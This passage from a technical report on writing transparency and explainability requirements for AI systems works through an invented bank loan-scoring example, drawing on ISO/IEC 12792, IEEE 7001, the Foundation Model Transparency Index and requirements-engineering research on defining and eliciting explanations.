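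The message about unusual apartments supports this reply. It directed people to what they needed to check, and it worked, even though it gave no reason for the model's prediction. UniBw's *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) adds that it is still unclear how explanations, users' perceptions and real-world outcomes are linked. A disappointing outcome therefore doesn't show whether people misunderstood the explanation or understood it but found it useless for the task.

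Other results count against the reply. Hunsicker and colleagues designed charts to expose errors, based on a format that had increased people's sense of understanding in an earlier study, but the charts made over-reliance worse. Haag compared explanations based on features, on examples and on what would have changed the result, and found no significant difference between them. Haag also found that most of the variation between studies came from five of the 68 results, while the rest clustered around a gain of 0.10. If well-chosen explanations helped a lot and badly chosen ones did a lot of harm, the results should be more spread out, unless hardly any researchers have chosen well so far.

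Haag's figures measure how accurately people classify cases, not whether an applicant can contest a refusal. Explanations of what would have changed the result did not improve accuracy (−0.02 standard deviations), but the CJEU suggested them for people affected by a decision, who have a different task. A bank's explanations may therefore help its applicants even if they don't help its officers, but the bank has to test them with applicants to find out.

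### Purposes for the loan example

The table gives each party in the loan example one main purpose. Trust isn't among the measures because the bank could increase it without improving any decisions. The thresholds are for the stakeholders to negotiate.

| Party | Purpose | Quality needed | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | Contest a wrong refusal | Explainability, with disclosure of the data used | Share of volunteers who find a planted error and appeal on that ground, and share who wrongly appeal when there is none |
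| Loan officer | Follow the score when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong | Both: reasons for the score, and disclosure of where the model tends to err | Share of correct scores followed and share of wrong scores overruled, as separate figures |
| Auditor | Check the bank's account of the scoring and establish who is responsible | Mainly transparency, with explanations of patterns in the refusals | Share of sampled cases in which two auditors, working separately, agree on what happened and who was responsible |
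| Developer | Find and fix faults | Explainability in technical terms | Share of planted faults found with the explanations, compared with the share found without them |

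## Writing and checking transparency requirements

Once the bank has decided what each party needs information for, an engineer can write a transparency requirement in five steps:

1. List the addressees. Nobody can test a requirement to inform "stakeholders" until it names groups that a tester could find and question.
2. Choose the items of information. Loan officers who have to decide when to overrule the model need to know where it tends to err, but not which hardware the developers trained it on.
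3. Set the form and timing. The same figures can help an officer who sees them next to a score and be useless to one who gets them in an annual report.
4. Record what the bank withholds, from whom and why. Without this record, an auditor can't tell whether the bank left an item out on purpose or forgot it.
5. Define the check. It should establish that the information exists, that it is accurate, and that it has reached the addressee.

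Engineers often have to go back and make an item more specific. If nobody can think of a check for "information about fairness", the item is too vague, and the engineer has to replace it with something like the refusal rate in each district.

### Breaking transparency down with a goal graph

Do Prado Leite and Cappelli drew their breakdown of transparency as a softgoal interdependency graph, a diagram that links softgoals to each other and to concrete measures a team could take. A "help" link means that a measure or softgoal contributes to another softgoal, and a "hurt" link means that it works against that softgoal. Engineers use the stronger labels "make" and "break" when one contribution is enough to achieve a softgoal or to rule it out.

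Transparency is at the top of the graph. The five softgoals directly below help to achieve it:

- accessibility, which means that people can get at the information
- usability, which means that they can use it without difficulty
- informativeness, which means that the information is complete, correct and up to date
- understandability, which means that people can make sense of it
- auditability, which means that someone can check it.

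Each of these has finer softgoals under it, such as traceability under auditability. Do Prado Leite and Cappelli went through three versions of the graph and demonstrated it on three example situations. Their work makes the graph a well-considered checklist, but it isn't evidence that teams who use the checklist build more transparent systems.

At the bottom of the graph, the engineer adds the measures under consideration. For the bank, with invented judgements, part of the result might look like this:

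| Measure | Accessibility | Informativeness | Understandability | Auditability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print a three-sentence notice on the application form | Helps | | Helps | |
| Send every applicant the full list of 40 features and their data sources | Helps | Helps | Hurts | Helps |
| Log the model version and inputs for every decision | | | | Helps |

The engineer should write down an argument for each link. The argument for linking the log to traceability could be that nobody can trace a decision to a model version the bank didn't record. A colleague who disagrees with the link can then challenge the argument. The engineer can see what a measure achieves by following the links upwards. The log helps traceability, which helps auditability, which helps transparency.

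The full list of features helps one softgoal and hurts another. The graph shows this conflict, but the stakeholders have to resolve it. Here they could split the measure, giving applicants the short notice and the auditor the full list. A team can also use the graph to spot gaps. If it has planned only the log, nothing in the graph supports accessibility, and applicants will learn nothing.

The links are opinions, so two engineers may draw different graphs for the same system. And since a link marked "helps" has no threshold, a tester can't tell from a finished graph whether the bank has met a requirement.

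### Choosing items from ISO/IEC 12792

After choosing measures, an engineer still has to decide which facts to disclose. The standard *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (ISO/IEC 12792:2025) sorts the facts that could be disclosed into four levels. The last column of the table applies these levels to the loan scoring.

| Level | Some of the items | Loan scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Labour practices, consumer needs, environmental effects | How the scoring has changed the loan officers' work |
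| System | Intended purposes, limitations, recommended and precluded uses, logging, performance | Meant for personal loans, not for business loans |
| Model | Type of technology, features, procedure for building the model, computing costs, correctness | The 40 features and the training procedure |
| Dataset | Provenance, properties, biases, preparation, maintenance | Past loans, with no repayment data for people the bank refused |

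Going through all four levels helps prevent documenting one thoroughly and forgetting another. Developers who know their model well might describe its training in detail but not mention that it should not be used for business loans. A supplier that has to write instructions for use under Article 13 of the AI Act could take many of the headings from the system level.

The taxonomy is modular, so the documentation of one system can refer to that of another. ISO/IEC give the example of an organisation that builds a general-purpose model into its own product. The organisation documents what the product is and isn't suitable for, refers to the model's existing documentation for the internal details, and leaves out advice about uses that don't concern the product. The bank could treat a credit rating from an outside agency in the same way, as long as the auditor can get the agency's documentation.

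ISO/IEC don't expect anyone to disclose every item. An organisation may have to protect proprietary source code, or a contract may forbid it to name the people who funded a dataset. Publishing what data labellers earned could violate their privacy. Some items don't apply, such as the language variety of the data in a system that only processes images. Others are impossible to provide, such as a comparison with similar systems when none exist. An organisation can also weigh the benefits of disclosing each item against the drawbacks, including possible harm to individuals.

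In its records, a bank should separate these reasons into "not applicable", meaning there is nothing to disclose, and "withheld", meaning the bank has information it has decided not to disclose. An entry for a withheld item could read: "The model's weights are withheld from applicants, who could use them to game the score, but are available to the auditor. The head of lending made this decision, which is due for review in a year." The auditor can then dispute the reason, which would be impossible if the entry were blank.

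ISO/IEC 12792 doesn't settle whether information has to reach stakeholders. Its introduction describes transparency as stakeholders receiving relevant information, but its section on the concept uses the older wording, "made available". A team that works from the standard therefore has to specify in its own requirements that stakeholders must receive the information.

### Model cards and datasheets

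Developers often deliver this kind of information as a model card, a short document on a model's intended uses, performance and limitations, or as a datasheet, which describes a dataset's collection and contents. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), which proposes an index of AI producers, gives a demanding list of what these documents should cover together, including data sources and licences, any measured results for subgroups, unsafe uses, and a dated history of incidents or changes. Marketing material and links that may stop working don't count.

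*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that many large AI companies publish a model card or technical report that leaves out essential facts about the model, such as its size and architecture. These documents would meet a requirement worded only as "the supplier provides a model card", so the bank should list the items it needs and let the supplier choose the format.

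### Grading transparency with IEEE 7001

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that also writes technical standards, took a different approach and set graded levels of transparency. In *IEEE P7001*, Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe the draft standard, which they helped to write. The draft covers five groups of stakeholders: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. For each group, it defines levels from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the most achievable). The published standard, IEEE 7001-2021, also has five levels for each group, according to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*.

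The drafters set level 1 at what a well-designed system already had or could easily add. They deliberately made the higher levels more demanding than practice at the time, and some of these levels depended on unfinished research. The table paraphrases the draft's levels for robots, covering two of the five groups.

| Level | For accident investigators | For users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A device records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident | A manual describes how the robot behaves in different circumstances |
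| 2 | A log records sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's movements, with date and time | The manual takes the form of an interactive visualisation or simulation |
| 3 | The log follows an open or industry standard and also records high-level decisions | The robot can answer "why did you just do that?" |
| 4 | The log also records the reasons for those decisions | The robot can answer "what would you do if…?" |
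| 5 | The designers also supply tools for visualising the log | Not defined |

To assess a robot at level 2 for accident investigators, an assessor checks whether it has a log, whether the log contains all three kinds of entry, and whether each entry has a date and time. The assessment is pass or fail, and the robot passes only if it demonstrably has the required property. Winfield and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional robot teddy bear that recognises faces and talks to children. An earlier risk assessment had found that the bear kept no log, which would have made accidents nearly impossible to investigate. With a log added, the bear reaches level 2 for investigators. It reaches only level 1 for the general public, by announcing that it is a robot whenever it wakes up.

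The levels can also serve as a specification before anyone builds the system. In another fictional case, a manufacturer plans a vacuum-cleaning robot for hospitals and requires level 3 for accident investigators. It also records that it doesn't require levels 4 and 5 because the robot has few behaviours and doesn't learn. The bank would also benefit from justifying the levels it leaves out, though the manufacturer's reason wouldn't apply to a model that learned its rules from data.

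The draft covered loan recommendation systems, and the published IEEE standard covers systems that can cause economic harm. The bank's auditor works much as an accident investigator does, but investigates past decisions rather than accidents. A rough equivalent of level 2 would be a dated log of the 40 inputs, the score and everything the officer entered.

Under the draft's rules, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for at least one group. A robot with a user manual could therefore "comply with IEEE 7001" even if it provides no information to accident investigators. Winfield and colleagues call such a bare statement of compliance misleading and want assessors to report the level for each group. A contract should also specify the level required for each group, for instance "level 3 for accident investigators".

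Some of the levels belong under explainability as this report uses the word, because a robot that answers "why did you just do that?" is giving a reason. The draft includes them under transparency because it treats explainability as the part of transparency that is accessible to non-experts. A team that keeps separate requirements for transparency and explainability should file these levels under explainability.

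### Scoring companies on 100 indicators

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best-known attempt to score transparency in practice. A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many uses. Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have used the index to score the companies that develop these models. The latest edition, from December 2025, covers 13 companies and one main model from each.

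The researchers define 100 indicators, each worth one point, in three groups called domains. Every indicator has a short definition, notes on what is enough to earn the point, and an example of a satisfactory disclosure. One indicator requires the company to disclose its five largest sources of licensed training data. Another requires the name of its web crawler and an explanation of how website owners can opt out.

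| Domain | Indicators | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream: data, labour, computing power and other resources behind the model | 34 | 9.2 |
| Model: its properties, capabilities, risks and release | 30 | 13.8 |
| Downstream: its use, effects and monitoring after release | 36 | 17.8 |

Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources. Two researchers then independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could respond to their first scores, and by the end of this stage their totals had risen by 9.7 points on average.

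The average final score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Every company published its terms of use and a log of changes to its model. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to measure the model's capabilities. Readers need this information to judge whether a good result reflects ability or memorization. Only IBM named its sources of licensed data.

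Releasing a model's weights didn't guarantee a high score. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta released theirs and finished in the bottom half. IBM and AI21 Labs also released theirs and were among the top three, so the difference came from what else the companies disclosed.

Companies also gave reasons for withholding information. Anthropic gave the same general sentence about competitive advantage and intellectual property for 27 indicators. Google sometimes named a particular risk, such as that details about training data could help attackers poison it by planting harmful examples. A specific reason like Google's is more useful than a general one because outsiders can examine it and ask whether a less detailed disclosure would avoid the risk.

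### Has transparency declined?

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025. Neither the rise nor the fall measures a change in transparency alone. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit reports, and much of the rise came from information that companies disclosed for the first time in those reports. For 2025 the researchers replaced or revised most of the indicators. Fifty-five are new, only nine are unchanged, and some are deliberately stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point by describing its model's capabilities as vaguely as "text generation", but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model for. The set of companies also changed.

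Of the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, seven scored lower in 2025, but that edition also used the new indicators. The clearest evidence of decline is that companies stopped disclosing specific facts. In 2024, AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data and OpenAI named its computing supplier, but neither did so in 2025. Companies therefore became more secretive in some respects, though the 17-point drop probably overstates the change.

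### What a transparency score leaves out

EleutherAI, a research group that develops open models, objected that the first edition rewarded paperwork. A company could raise its score by hiring people to write something about every indicator, whether or not the documents were useful. OpenAI's GPT-4 received half the points for methods and basic properties, although in EleutherAI's view the company had disclosed nothing of substance about how it built the model. Public weights and training data were worth only three points out of 100, although outsiders often can't test a company's claims without them.

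The EleutherAI critics had a stake in BLOOM-Z's score, since they had worked on the model or belonged to institutions involved in it. They argued that the model deserved 85 points in the Index. But some of their complaints are easy to check. They report, for example, that the Index marked BLOOM-Z down because its developers had not stated who owned the computers that trained it, although this information was in a paper linked at the start of the model's documentation.

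*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) points out that the 2024 edition relied on what companies reported about themselves. It proposes software that collects and scores public documentation without the companies' cooperation, but the software still scores how complete the documents are. *Measuring What Matters* goes further and gives no credit for a company's unaudited statements about itself unless outsiders can verify the evidence for them. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) cites earlier work warning that disclosure rules can be easy to adopt and still fail to protect consumers.

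The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), already concedes part of this, acknowledging that companies might game the scores without becoming more transparent and advising readers to use them alongside other measures of how companies behave. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) defends counting only explicit, public statements by arguing that this lets anyone repeat the scoring. It adds that transparency does no good unless independent auditors and the people affected are involved. The 2025 edition responds with the stricter indicators and a new rule that an evaluation counts as reproducible only if the company publishes the code and prompts.

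The stricter indicators respond well to the complaint about empty documents, but they don't show whether the disclosures are true. For example, IBM states that one of its models cost 10 million dollars to build. Anyone can confirm that IBM made this statement, but not that the figure is right. Outsiders can test a claim when they have the code and prompts, but only AI21 Labs and IBM published these for their capability tests. The Index also doesn't measure whether anyone read a disclosure or acted on it.

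Public information can easily go unnoticed. Wan and colleagues searched for disclosures by the six companies that hadn't submitted reports, while an AI agent carried out the same search. For each company, the agent found more relevant information on an average of 13 of the 100 indicators, and the researchers found more on 8. The researchers were experts who had spent weeks on the search, so a refused applicant with half an hour would presumably find far less.

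A bank can use an index like this to find items it has forgotten. To decide whether it has met a requirement, it also needs to check that the information is accurate and has been delivered.

### Three requirements for the loan scoring

The table lists three transparency requirements for the loan example, written by following the five steps. All the figures are invented.

| | Notice to applicants | Note on weak spots | Decision record |
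|---|---|---|---|
| Addressee | Everyone who applies for a loan | The bank's 20 loan officers | The outside auditor |
| Information | That a model scores applications, what kinds of data it uses, and how to correct an error | The groups of borrowers whose defaults the model predicted worst last year, with the predicted and actual rates | The model version, the 40 inputs, the score, the officer's decision and the time |
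| Form and timing | Three sentences directly above the signature line | Known to officers before they decide on an application | A file within two working days of a request, for any decision in the past five years |
| Withheld, and why | The model's weights, because applicants could use them to game the score | The records of individual borrowers, for privacy | Nothing, since the auditor has signed a confidentiality agreement |
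| Acceptance criterion | The notice is on every version of the form and matches the auditor's own findings. Of 100 applicants asked the next day, at least 80 know that a model scores applications. | The auditor recalculates every rate from the loan records and gets the same figure to the nearest percentage point. Asked without warning, at least 18 officers can name the groups. | The auditor picks 100 past decisions at random. All 100 files are complete, and running the stored model on the stored inputs gives the recorded score each time. |

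The criterion for applicants tests whether the notice reached them, not whether they understand how the model arrives at a score.

The auditor can check the decision record without questioning anyone, but needs a large enough sample. If 3% of the bank's records were faulty, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. If 1% were faulty, or 200 of the 20,000 records the bank creates each year, the sample would miss all of them about 37% of the time. A bank that can't tolerate 200 faulty records a year needs a larger sample.

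### Accurate information that never arrives

Suppose the bank meets the second requirement by putting the note on its intranet, in a folder called "Risk documentation". The note states that the model predicted 4% of self-employed borrowers would default last year, while 9% did, and lists no other group. The auditor recalculates both figures from the loan records, and they match the note.

Then the auditor asks the 20 officers which borrowers the model scores least reliably. Only five mention the self-employed. The intranet's access log shows that four officers have ever opened the note, and the fifth heard about it from a colleague. The criterion requires 18, so the bank fails, even though the information is accurate and available to every officer. The other 15 officers still trust a self-employed applicant's score as much as any other.

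If the requirement had been only that the bank "makes the information available to loan officers", the bank would have passed. It would also have earned the point in an index that counts disclosures.

The bank could show the note next to the score whenever the applicant is self-employed, like the message about unusual apartments in the experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues. This would be better than emailing the note to all 20 officers, which would prove that it was delivered but not that anyone had read it. After a month, the auditor can ask the officers the same question again.

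## Writing explainability requirements

The note to the loan officers failed because it never reached them. An explanation can also be accurate and reach its addressee but still fail because the addressee doesn't understand it. An engineer who writes an explainability requirement must therefore decide more in advance than one who writes a transparency requirement. Requirements engineers have published definitions of explainability, and the variables in these definitions can serve as a list of the decisions to make.

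### Definitions with blanks to fill in

Köhl and colleagues first define an explanation. A piece of information explains an aspect Y of an explanandum X (the thing to be explained) to a target group G in a context C if any representative of G who processes it in C comes to understand X with respect to Y. A system is explainable to G in C, with respect to Y, if some means can produce such an explanation in C.

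If the explanandum (the thing to be explained) is a refused loan application, the aspect to explain could be why the applicant's score was so low or why the bank set the cutoff at 600. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the other, so the requirement "explain the refusal" is incomplete.

The representative is there to deal with exceptions. Bohlender and Köhl point out that some drivers can't read maps, which shouldn't stop a symbol on a map from counting as an explanation for drivers in general. A representative therefore has the knowledge and abilities characteristic of the group, and somebody has to decide what those are. A deaf driver can't hear a spoken explanation, so whether it counts as an explanation for "drivers" depends on whether the group's description includes the ability to hear. Similarly, a bank that sends only printed letters is treating sight as characteristic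 of its applicants, perhaps without realizing it.

Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021), in *Exploring Explainability*, reviewed 229 papers and discussed the competing definitions with six philosophers and psychologists. They define a system S as explainable to an addressee A, for an aspect X and in a context C, if and only if an entity E (the explainer) gives A a body of information I that enables A to understand X in C. They found nine kinds of aspect in the papers, including the system as a whole, a single decision, the model's internals, its predictive accuracy and its information about the user. A context consists of a person, a system, a task and an environment, and contexts can differ in time pressure and stakes.

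Under both definitions, read literally, a system is explainable as long as somebody or something can explain it. A bank's system would qualify if its chief developer could explain any refusal in an afternoon, even if the developer never spoke to an applicant. A requirement therefore has to specify who gives the explanation and when.

In *In Terms of Explainability*, published in August 2026, Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger combine these definitions with two others. The table compares the results.

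| What the definition names | Köhl and colleagues | Chazette and colleagues | *In Terms of Explainability* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Representative of a target group | Addressee | Representative of a target group |
| Subject | An aspect of the explanandum | An aspect of the system | The explanandum, which can be a system or an aspect of it |
| Situation | One context | One context | One context for the event and another for the explanation |
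| Explainer | A means of producing explanations | An entity | A means belonging to a system that may differ from the one explained |
| Goal | Not named | Not named | An explainability goal |
| Quality of the explanation | The representative understands | The addressee is able to understand | The information is provably correct and measurably contributes to understanding |

Leue and colleagues illustrate the two contexts with a coffee machine that doesn't carry out Bob's order. Later, an app on Bob's phone explains that the machine was still being cleaned. The app is the explainer, the machine is the system explained, and the explanation comes at a different time and place from the event. The same is true of the loan scoring if the model scores an application on Tuesday and another program writes the letter on Friday. The letter has to describe the model and data used on Tuesday, even if the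 developers updated the model on Wednesday.

The new definition is also weaker than Köhl and colleagues', since a single explanation only has to contribute to understanding. This is realistic, because people often explain things over several exchanges. But it also means that a letter that helps applicants only slightly can qualify, so the requirement has to specify how much understanding is enough.

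The demand for "provably correct" information is harder to meet. Leue and colleagues think engineers can meet it by deriving explanations from correct models of the system, though the researchers concede that models of its surroundings always simplify. The bank can rerun its loan-scoring model to prove that a changed input would have produced a score of 620, but it usually can't prove why training gave missed payments their weight. Leue and colleagues checked their proposal against two invented traffic scenarios, so nobody yet knows how well it works for a learned model.

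Their definition includes a goal but doesn't require the explanation to achieve it. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) proposes a stricter rule, under which a model is explainable only if the explanation is accurate to the model, uses language the audience can understand, and fulfils its purpose. Requirement writers should adopt this last condition. Without it, a bank could meet the requirement by sending applicants accurate, understandable letters that they can't use to contest a decision.

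### Finding out whether anyone needs an explanation

Before filling in the variables, the engineer should find out whether an explanation is needed. Chazette and Schneider's survey of 107 software users, which they first reported with Karras in 2019, shows how much the answer depends on the question. Respondents imagined a navigation system suggesting an unfamiliar route for a journey they had made before. All of them answered for a smartphone, and the 20 who also used a navigation system built into a car answered for that too. Of the 127 answers, 91 (72%) expressed interest or extreme interest in an explanation. Among the car users, 19 of 20 did.

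The researchers also asked respondents to describe a time when they hadn't understood software they regularly used. Only 24 people answered, and 19 of their answers were usable. The question was optional and took more effort than ticking a box, so the lack of answers doesn't prove that the other respondents had never been confused. But the low number fits people's tendency to overstate their needs when asked directly.

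The survey is more useful for deciding what to explain and when. When asked what a good explanation of the new route would contain, respondents mostly wanted to know why the system had changed it (53% of coded answers) or what information it had used (35%), and only 12% of answers concerned how the system worked internally. Two thirds of the respondents wanted explanations only on demand, 28% only when something exceptional happened, and two people never wanted any. The disadvantage they named most often was unnecessary information. Nearly all the respondents were comfortable with technology, and 90 of the 107 lived in Brazil, so a bank elsewhere should ask its own applicants.

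For *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems*, Droste, Deters and colleagues (2024) asked 84 people in early 2023 to name the three pieces of software they had used most recently. Participants then said what had frustrated or confused them and what they would still like to know. The researchers avoided asking whether people wanted explanations. Instead, three researchers searched the answers for explanation needs, including implicit ones such as a remark that some functions weren't obvious. They found 315 needs in reports on 252 pieces of software and sorted them into five categories.

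| Category | Share of needs | What a bank might hear (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 50.5% | "How do I upload my payslip?" |
| System behaviour | 30.2% | "Why did you refuse my application?" |
| Domain knowledge | 8.6% | "What is a debt ratio?" |
| Privacy and security | 7.3% | "Who can see my payment history?" |
| User interface | 3.5% | "Where did the upload button go?" |

Half of the needs were about how to operate the software. Only 4.8% were needs for an explanation of an algorithm or its output, the subject of most research on explainable AI. The software was mostly messengers, office programs, streaming services and similar products, so a bank can't use these shares to estimate how many applicants want reasons for a refusal. The shares do suggest that when a manager reports that "users need more explanations", the users may need a better manual. System behaviour is the main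 category that calls for an explainability requirement in the sense used here. A plain disclosure can answer the question about payment history.

The categories also work as an interview checklist if the engineer withholds them at first. According to Obaidi and colleagues' summary of the industrial comparison *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?* (2025), participants named more needs, and more varied ones, when the researchers introduced a taxonomy after a round of free answers.

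### From variables to a sentence

The Aalto University researchers who studied the guidelines of 16 organisations turned the variables into four questions: to whom to explain, what to explain, in what situation, and who explains. Their template puts the answers into one sentence, in which an addressee asks for an explanation of some aspect from an explainer in a context. In 2023 they reported on applying both with practitioners. For the bank, the sentence might read: "As a refused applicant, I want an explanation of my low score from the bank's letter when I learn of the refusal."

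This sentence is already much better than most of the guideline sentences the researchers had collected, and a bank could write others like it with its stakeholders in a single meeting. But the four questions don't cover the goal or the acceptance criterion. An engineer can add the goal by continuing the sentence with "so that", as in user stories (short requirements written from a user's point of view), but the criterion needs a separate sentence.

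The phrase "my low score" also does not specify what kind of reasons the applicant should get. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2018) distinguish explanations by source, depth and scope. The examples in the table are invented.

| Dimension | Possible values | Loan scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Source: where the reasons come from | Post hoc rationalisation | A separate program infers reasons by comparing past applications with their scores |
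| | Introspection | The reasons come from the calculation that produced the score |
| Depth: how far back they go | Identity of the attributes | "Your payment history counted against you." |
| | Use of the attributes | "Three missed payments lowered your score by 80 points." |
| | Model | "In the loans the model learned from, most borrowers with three missed payments defaulted." |
| Scope: what they cover | Justification | Why the bank refused this application |
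| | Teaching | Which kinds of application the bank refuses |

"Justification" here means that the explanation concerns a particular decision or group of decisions. It doesn't have the ISO/IEC meaning of a reason that the system may never have used.

Sheh and Monteath argue that different applications need different kinds of explanation. If a service robot surprises its user, a plausible explanation that the user accepts may be better than the true one. For investigating failures or checking legal compliance, they require introspective explanations that go as deep as the model. They note that most explanation systems for machine learning at the time offered post hoc rationalisations, and that the recipient may be unable to tell these from introspective explanations. A bank that needs introspective explanations therefore has to write this into the requirement.

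An explanation's source doesn't determine whether it is true. For example, a program with no access to a model's calculation can query the model and find that an applicant would have scored 620 without the missed payments. This statement is near the post hoc end of the scale, but it is exactly right about the model, and an auditor can confirm it in seconds. For statements like this, the requirement should specify what has to be true and let the developers choose how to produce the statement.

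### A guideline for the wording

Obaidi and colleagues studied how to word explainability requirements. They screened 70 papers and kept eight on the qualities of good requirements. They also interviewed three software developers, who complained about vague phrasing and missing detail but named no quality that was missing from the literature. Removing overlaps left 21 qualities, which 20 practitioners rated for usefulness. They rated nearly all of them highly, so they were also asked to pick the five most and the five least important.

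The resulting guideline has ten properties, most of which concern language. A requirement should be unambiguous, clear, understandable, readable and objective, with defined terms. It should also follow a set structure and be singular, which means it covers one thing and the writer splits up long chains of "and". To be verifiable, it needs measurable criteria instead of words like "appropriate" or "intuitive". To be complete, it must name the actor, the trigger, the system's behaviour and the expected outcome.

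The ten properties do not include correctness, although the practitioners had placed it among the most important. The researchers left it out because nobody can judge from the text alone whether a requirement matches what the stakeholder needs. A requirement can therefore satisfy all ten properties and still specify the wrong explanation, which only validation with stakeholders will reveal.

The group also built a tool based on the guideline. A language model drafts a requirement from a user's complaint, scores the draft on each property and suggests corrections. The engineer then revises the draft. The researchers wanted to improve on fully automatic approaches such as the one in *Automatic Generation of Explainability Requirements and Software Explanations From User Reviews* (2025). They say language models without such guidance often produce imprecise, inconsistent or incomplete requirements.

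Six practitioners each wrote three requirements by hand, following the guideline, and then three with the tool. The average time per requirement fell by 23.5%, from 1 minute 51 seconds to 1 minute 25 seconds. Everyone worked by hand first, so practice may account for part of the gain. Ratings by 18 developers showed no significant difference in quality between the two methods.

Saving 26 seconds matters little to a bank that writes a dozen explainability requirements, and the tool used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024 that newer ones have long surpassed. The tool's failures are more instructive. One of the worst-rated requirements called for explanations that would make a mathematics app's interface "easier to understand", and suggested tooltips and clear error messages. It didn't specify which parts of the interface confused people, when the explanations should appear or how anyone would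 check them. The user's review may not have contained this information, in which case somebody would have had to ask the user, because rewording the requirement wouldn't have helped.

### Rewriting a weak requirement

Suppose the bank's specification contains the sentence "Decisions shall be explainable to customers." It's short and readable, but it leaves every variable open.

The bank's goal is to let refused applicants contest a wrong refusal, so the addressee is the refused applicant, not the customer. The engineer still has to describe a representative applicant, here an adult with no training in finance or statistics.

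> Refused applicants without financial training shall understand the decision well enough to contest it if it is wrong.

"The decision" could still mean the model's 40 features, the limit of 600 or the quality of the training data. An applicant is well placed to spot a mistake in the bank's file, such as somebody else's missed payment. The aspect to explain could therefore be the entries that counted most against the applicant, including those they can't change.

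The requirement has to define "the most damage" by specifying how to measure it, because different methods would produce different rankings. For example, the engineer could have the program replace one entry at a time with the typical value among approved applicants, run the model again and rank the entries by how much the score rises. Including more entries makes the letter more complete but also longer, and the bank can decide how many to include by trying out letters on a few people.

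> Refused applicants without financial training shall learn which three entries in their file lowered their score most, so that they can contest the refusal if an entry is wrong.

The context is a person reading a letter at home, with a lot at stake, no time pressure and nobody to ask, so the letter has to make sense without help. It should also give the reasons from the start, because an applicant who doesn't suspect a mistake has no cause to ask for them. Most respondents in the navigation survey preferred explanations on demand, but they were thinking of software they use all the time and can query whenever they like.

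The explainer is the program that writes the letters from the stored model version and inputs. Refusals in which an officer overruled the model need a separate requirement, because nobody can check an officer's reason by running the model again.

> For every refusal that follows the model's recommendation, the letter program lists the three entries that lowered the applicant's score most, with what the bank has on file for each, so that an applicant without financial training can contest the refusal if an entry is wrong.

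An acceptance criterion now has to cover both accuracy and use. The auditor can check accuracy by recalculating the ranking for a random sample of 300 letters. If 1% of all letters are wrong, a sample of that size has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The bank can check use with the test in which volunteers look for planted errors in fictitious files.

The finished sentence doesn't cover telling applicants what would have led to approval, which the CJEU suggested as a possible explanation and which many applicants will want to know. The engineer could add this with another "and", but it is better to follow the guideline's rule of one thing per requirement, because advice on getting approved has a different goal and a different test. To pass that test, the model's score must reach 600 when the auditor makes the stated change. If one requirement covered both and the advice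 failed its test, it would be unclear whether the bank had met the requirement.

### The same system, explained to its developers

The bank's developers need explanations that help them find faults in the model. The applicants' letter would be nearly useless for that, because three entries from one file can't show that the model penalises a whole district. The developers need to see patterns across all applications and, when a pattern looks suspicious, to know which training data produced it.

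Sheh and Monteath give the example of a military system that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. Highlighting the part of the image that misled the system shows which attributes were involved. The people in charge would also want to know how the system learned the mistake, because that may show where it will repeat it. The bank's developers are in a similar position, so they have to require explanations at the depth that Sheh and Monteath call "model".

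Counting the faults that developers repair does not fully measure success. Bohlender and Köhl warn that an engineer who receives a ready-made fix may remove a bug without understanding it. A tool that only marked the faulty training records would do well in such a count. The criterion in the table therefore also requires developers to predict which other applications a fault affects. All the figures are invented.

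| | Requirement for applicants | Requirement for developers |
|---|---|---|
| Addressee | Refused applicants with no training in finance or statistics | The developers who maintain the model |
| Goal | Contest a wrong refusal | Find and fix faults before a new version goes into use |
| Aspect | The three entries that lowered this score most, and what the file says | How each feature affects scores across all applications, and which training records account for a pattern |
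| Context | At home, alone, on receiving the refusal | At work, with two days for each new version and full access to the data |
| Explainer | The letter program, using the stored model and inputs | A separate analysis tool that the developers operate |
| Acceptance criterion | The auditor's ranking matches all 300 sampled letters. Of 50 volunteers whose file contains an error in one of the three entries, at least 40 appeal on that ground. Of 50 whose file is correct, at most 5 appeal. | Of 20 planted faults, the developers look for 10 with the tool and 10 without. They find at least 8 with it, and at least 3 more than without it. For each fault found with the tool, they sort ten applications into affected and unaffected with at most one mistake. |

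The two requirements apply to the same model but have almost nothing else in common. The developers' explanation can be long, technical and full of customer data that applicants are not allowed to see. If the bank had written a single requirement that scoring be "explainable to stakeholders", its developers would probably have built a tool for their own needs and sent applicants a shortened version of its output.

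### When not to require an explanation

A real need for understanding doesn't always justify an explanation. Obaidi and colleagues distinguish three ways to respond to one: replying to the user directly, building an explanation into the software, or changing the system so that the question no longer arises. Suppose loan officers keep asking why some scores drop after an applicant corrects an address, and the cause is a form that deletes the income field whenever someone edits the page. The bank should repair the form, because even an accurate explanation of the drop would leave the fault in place.

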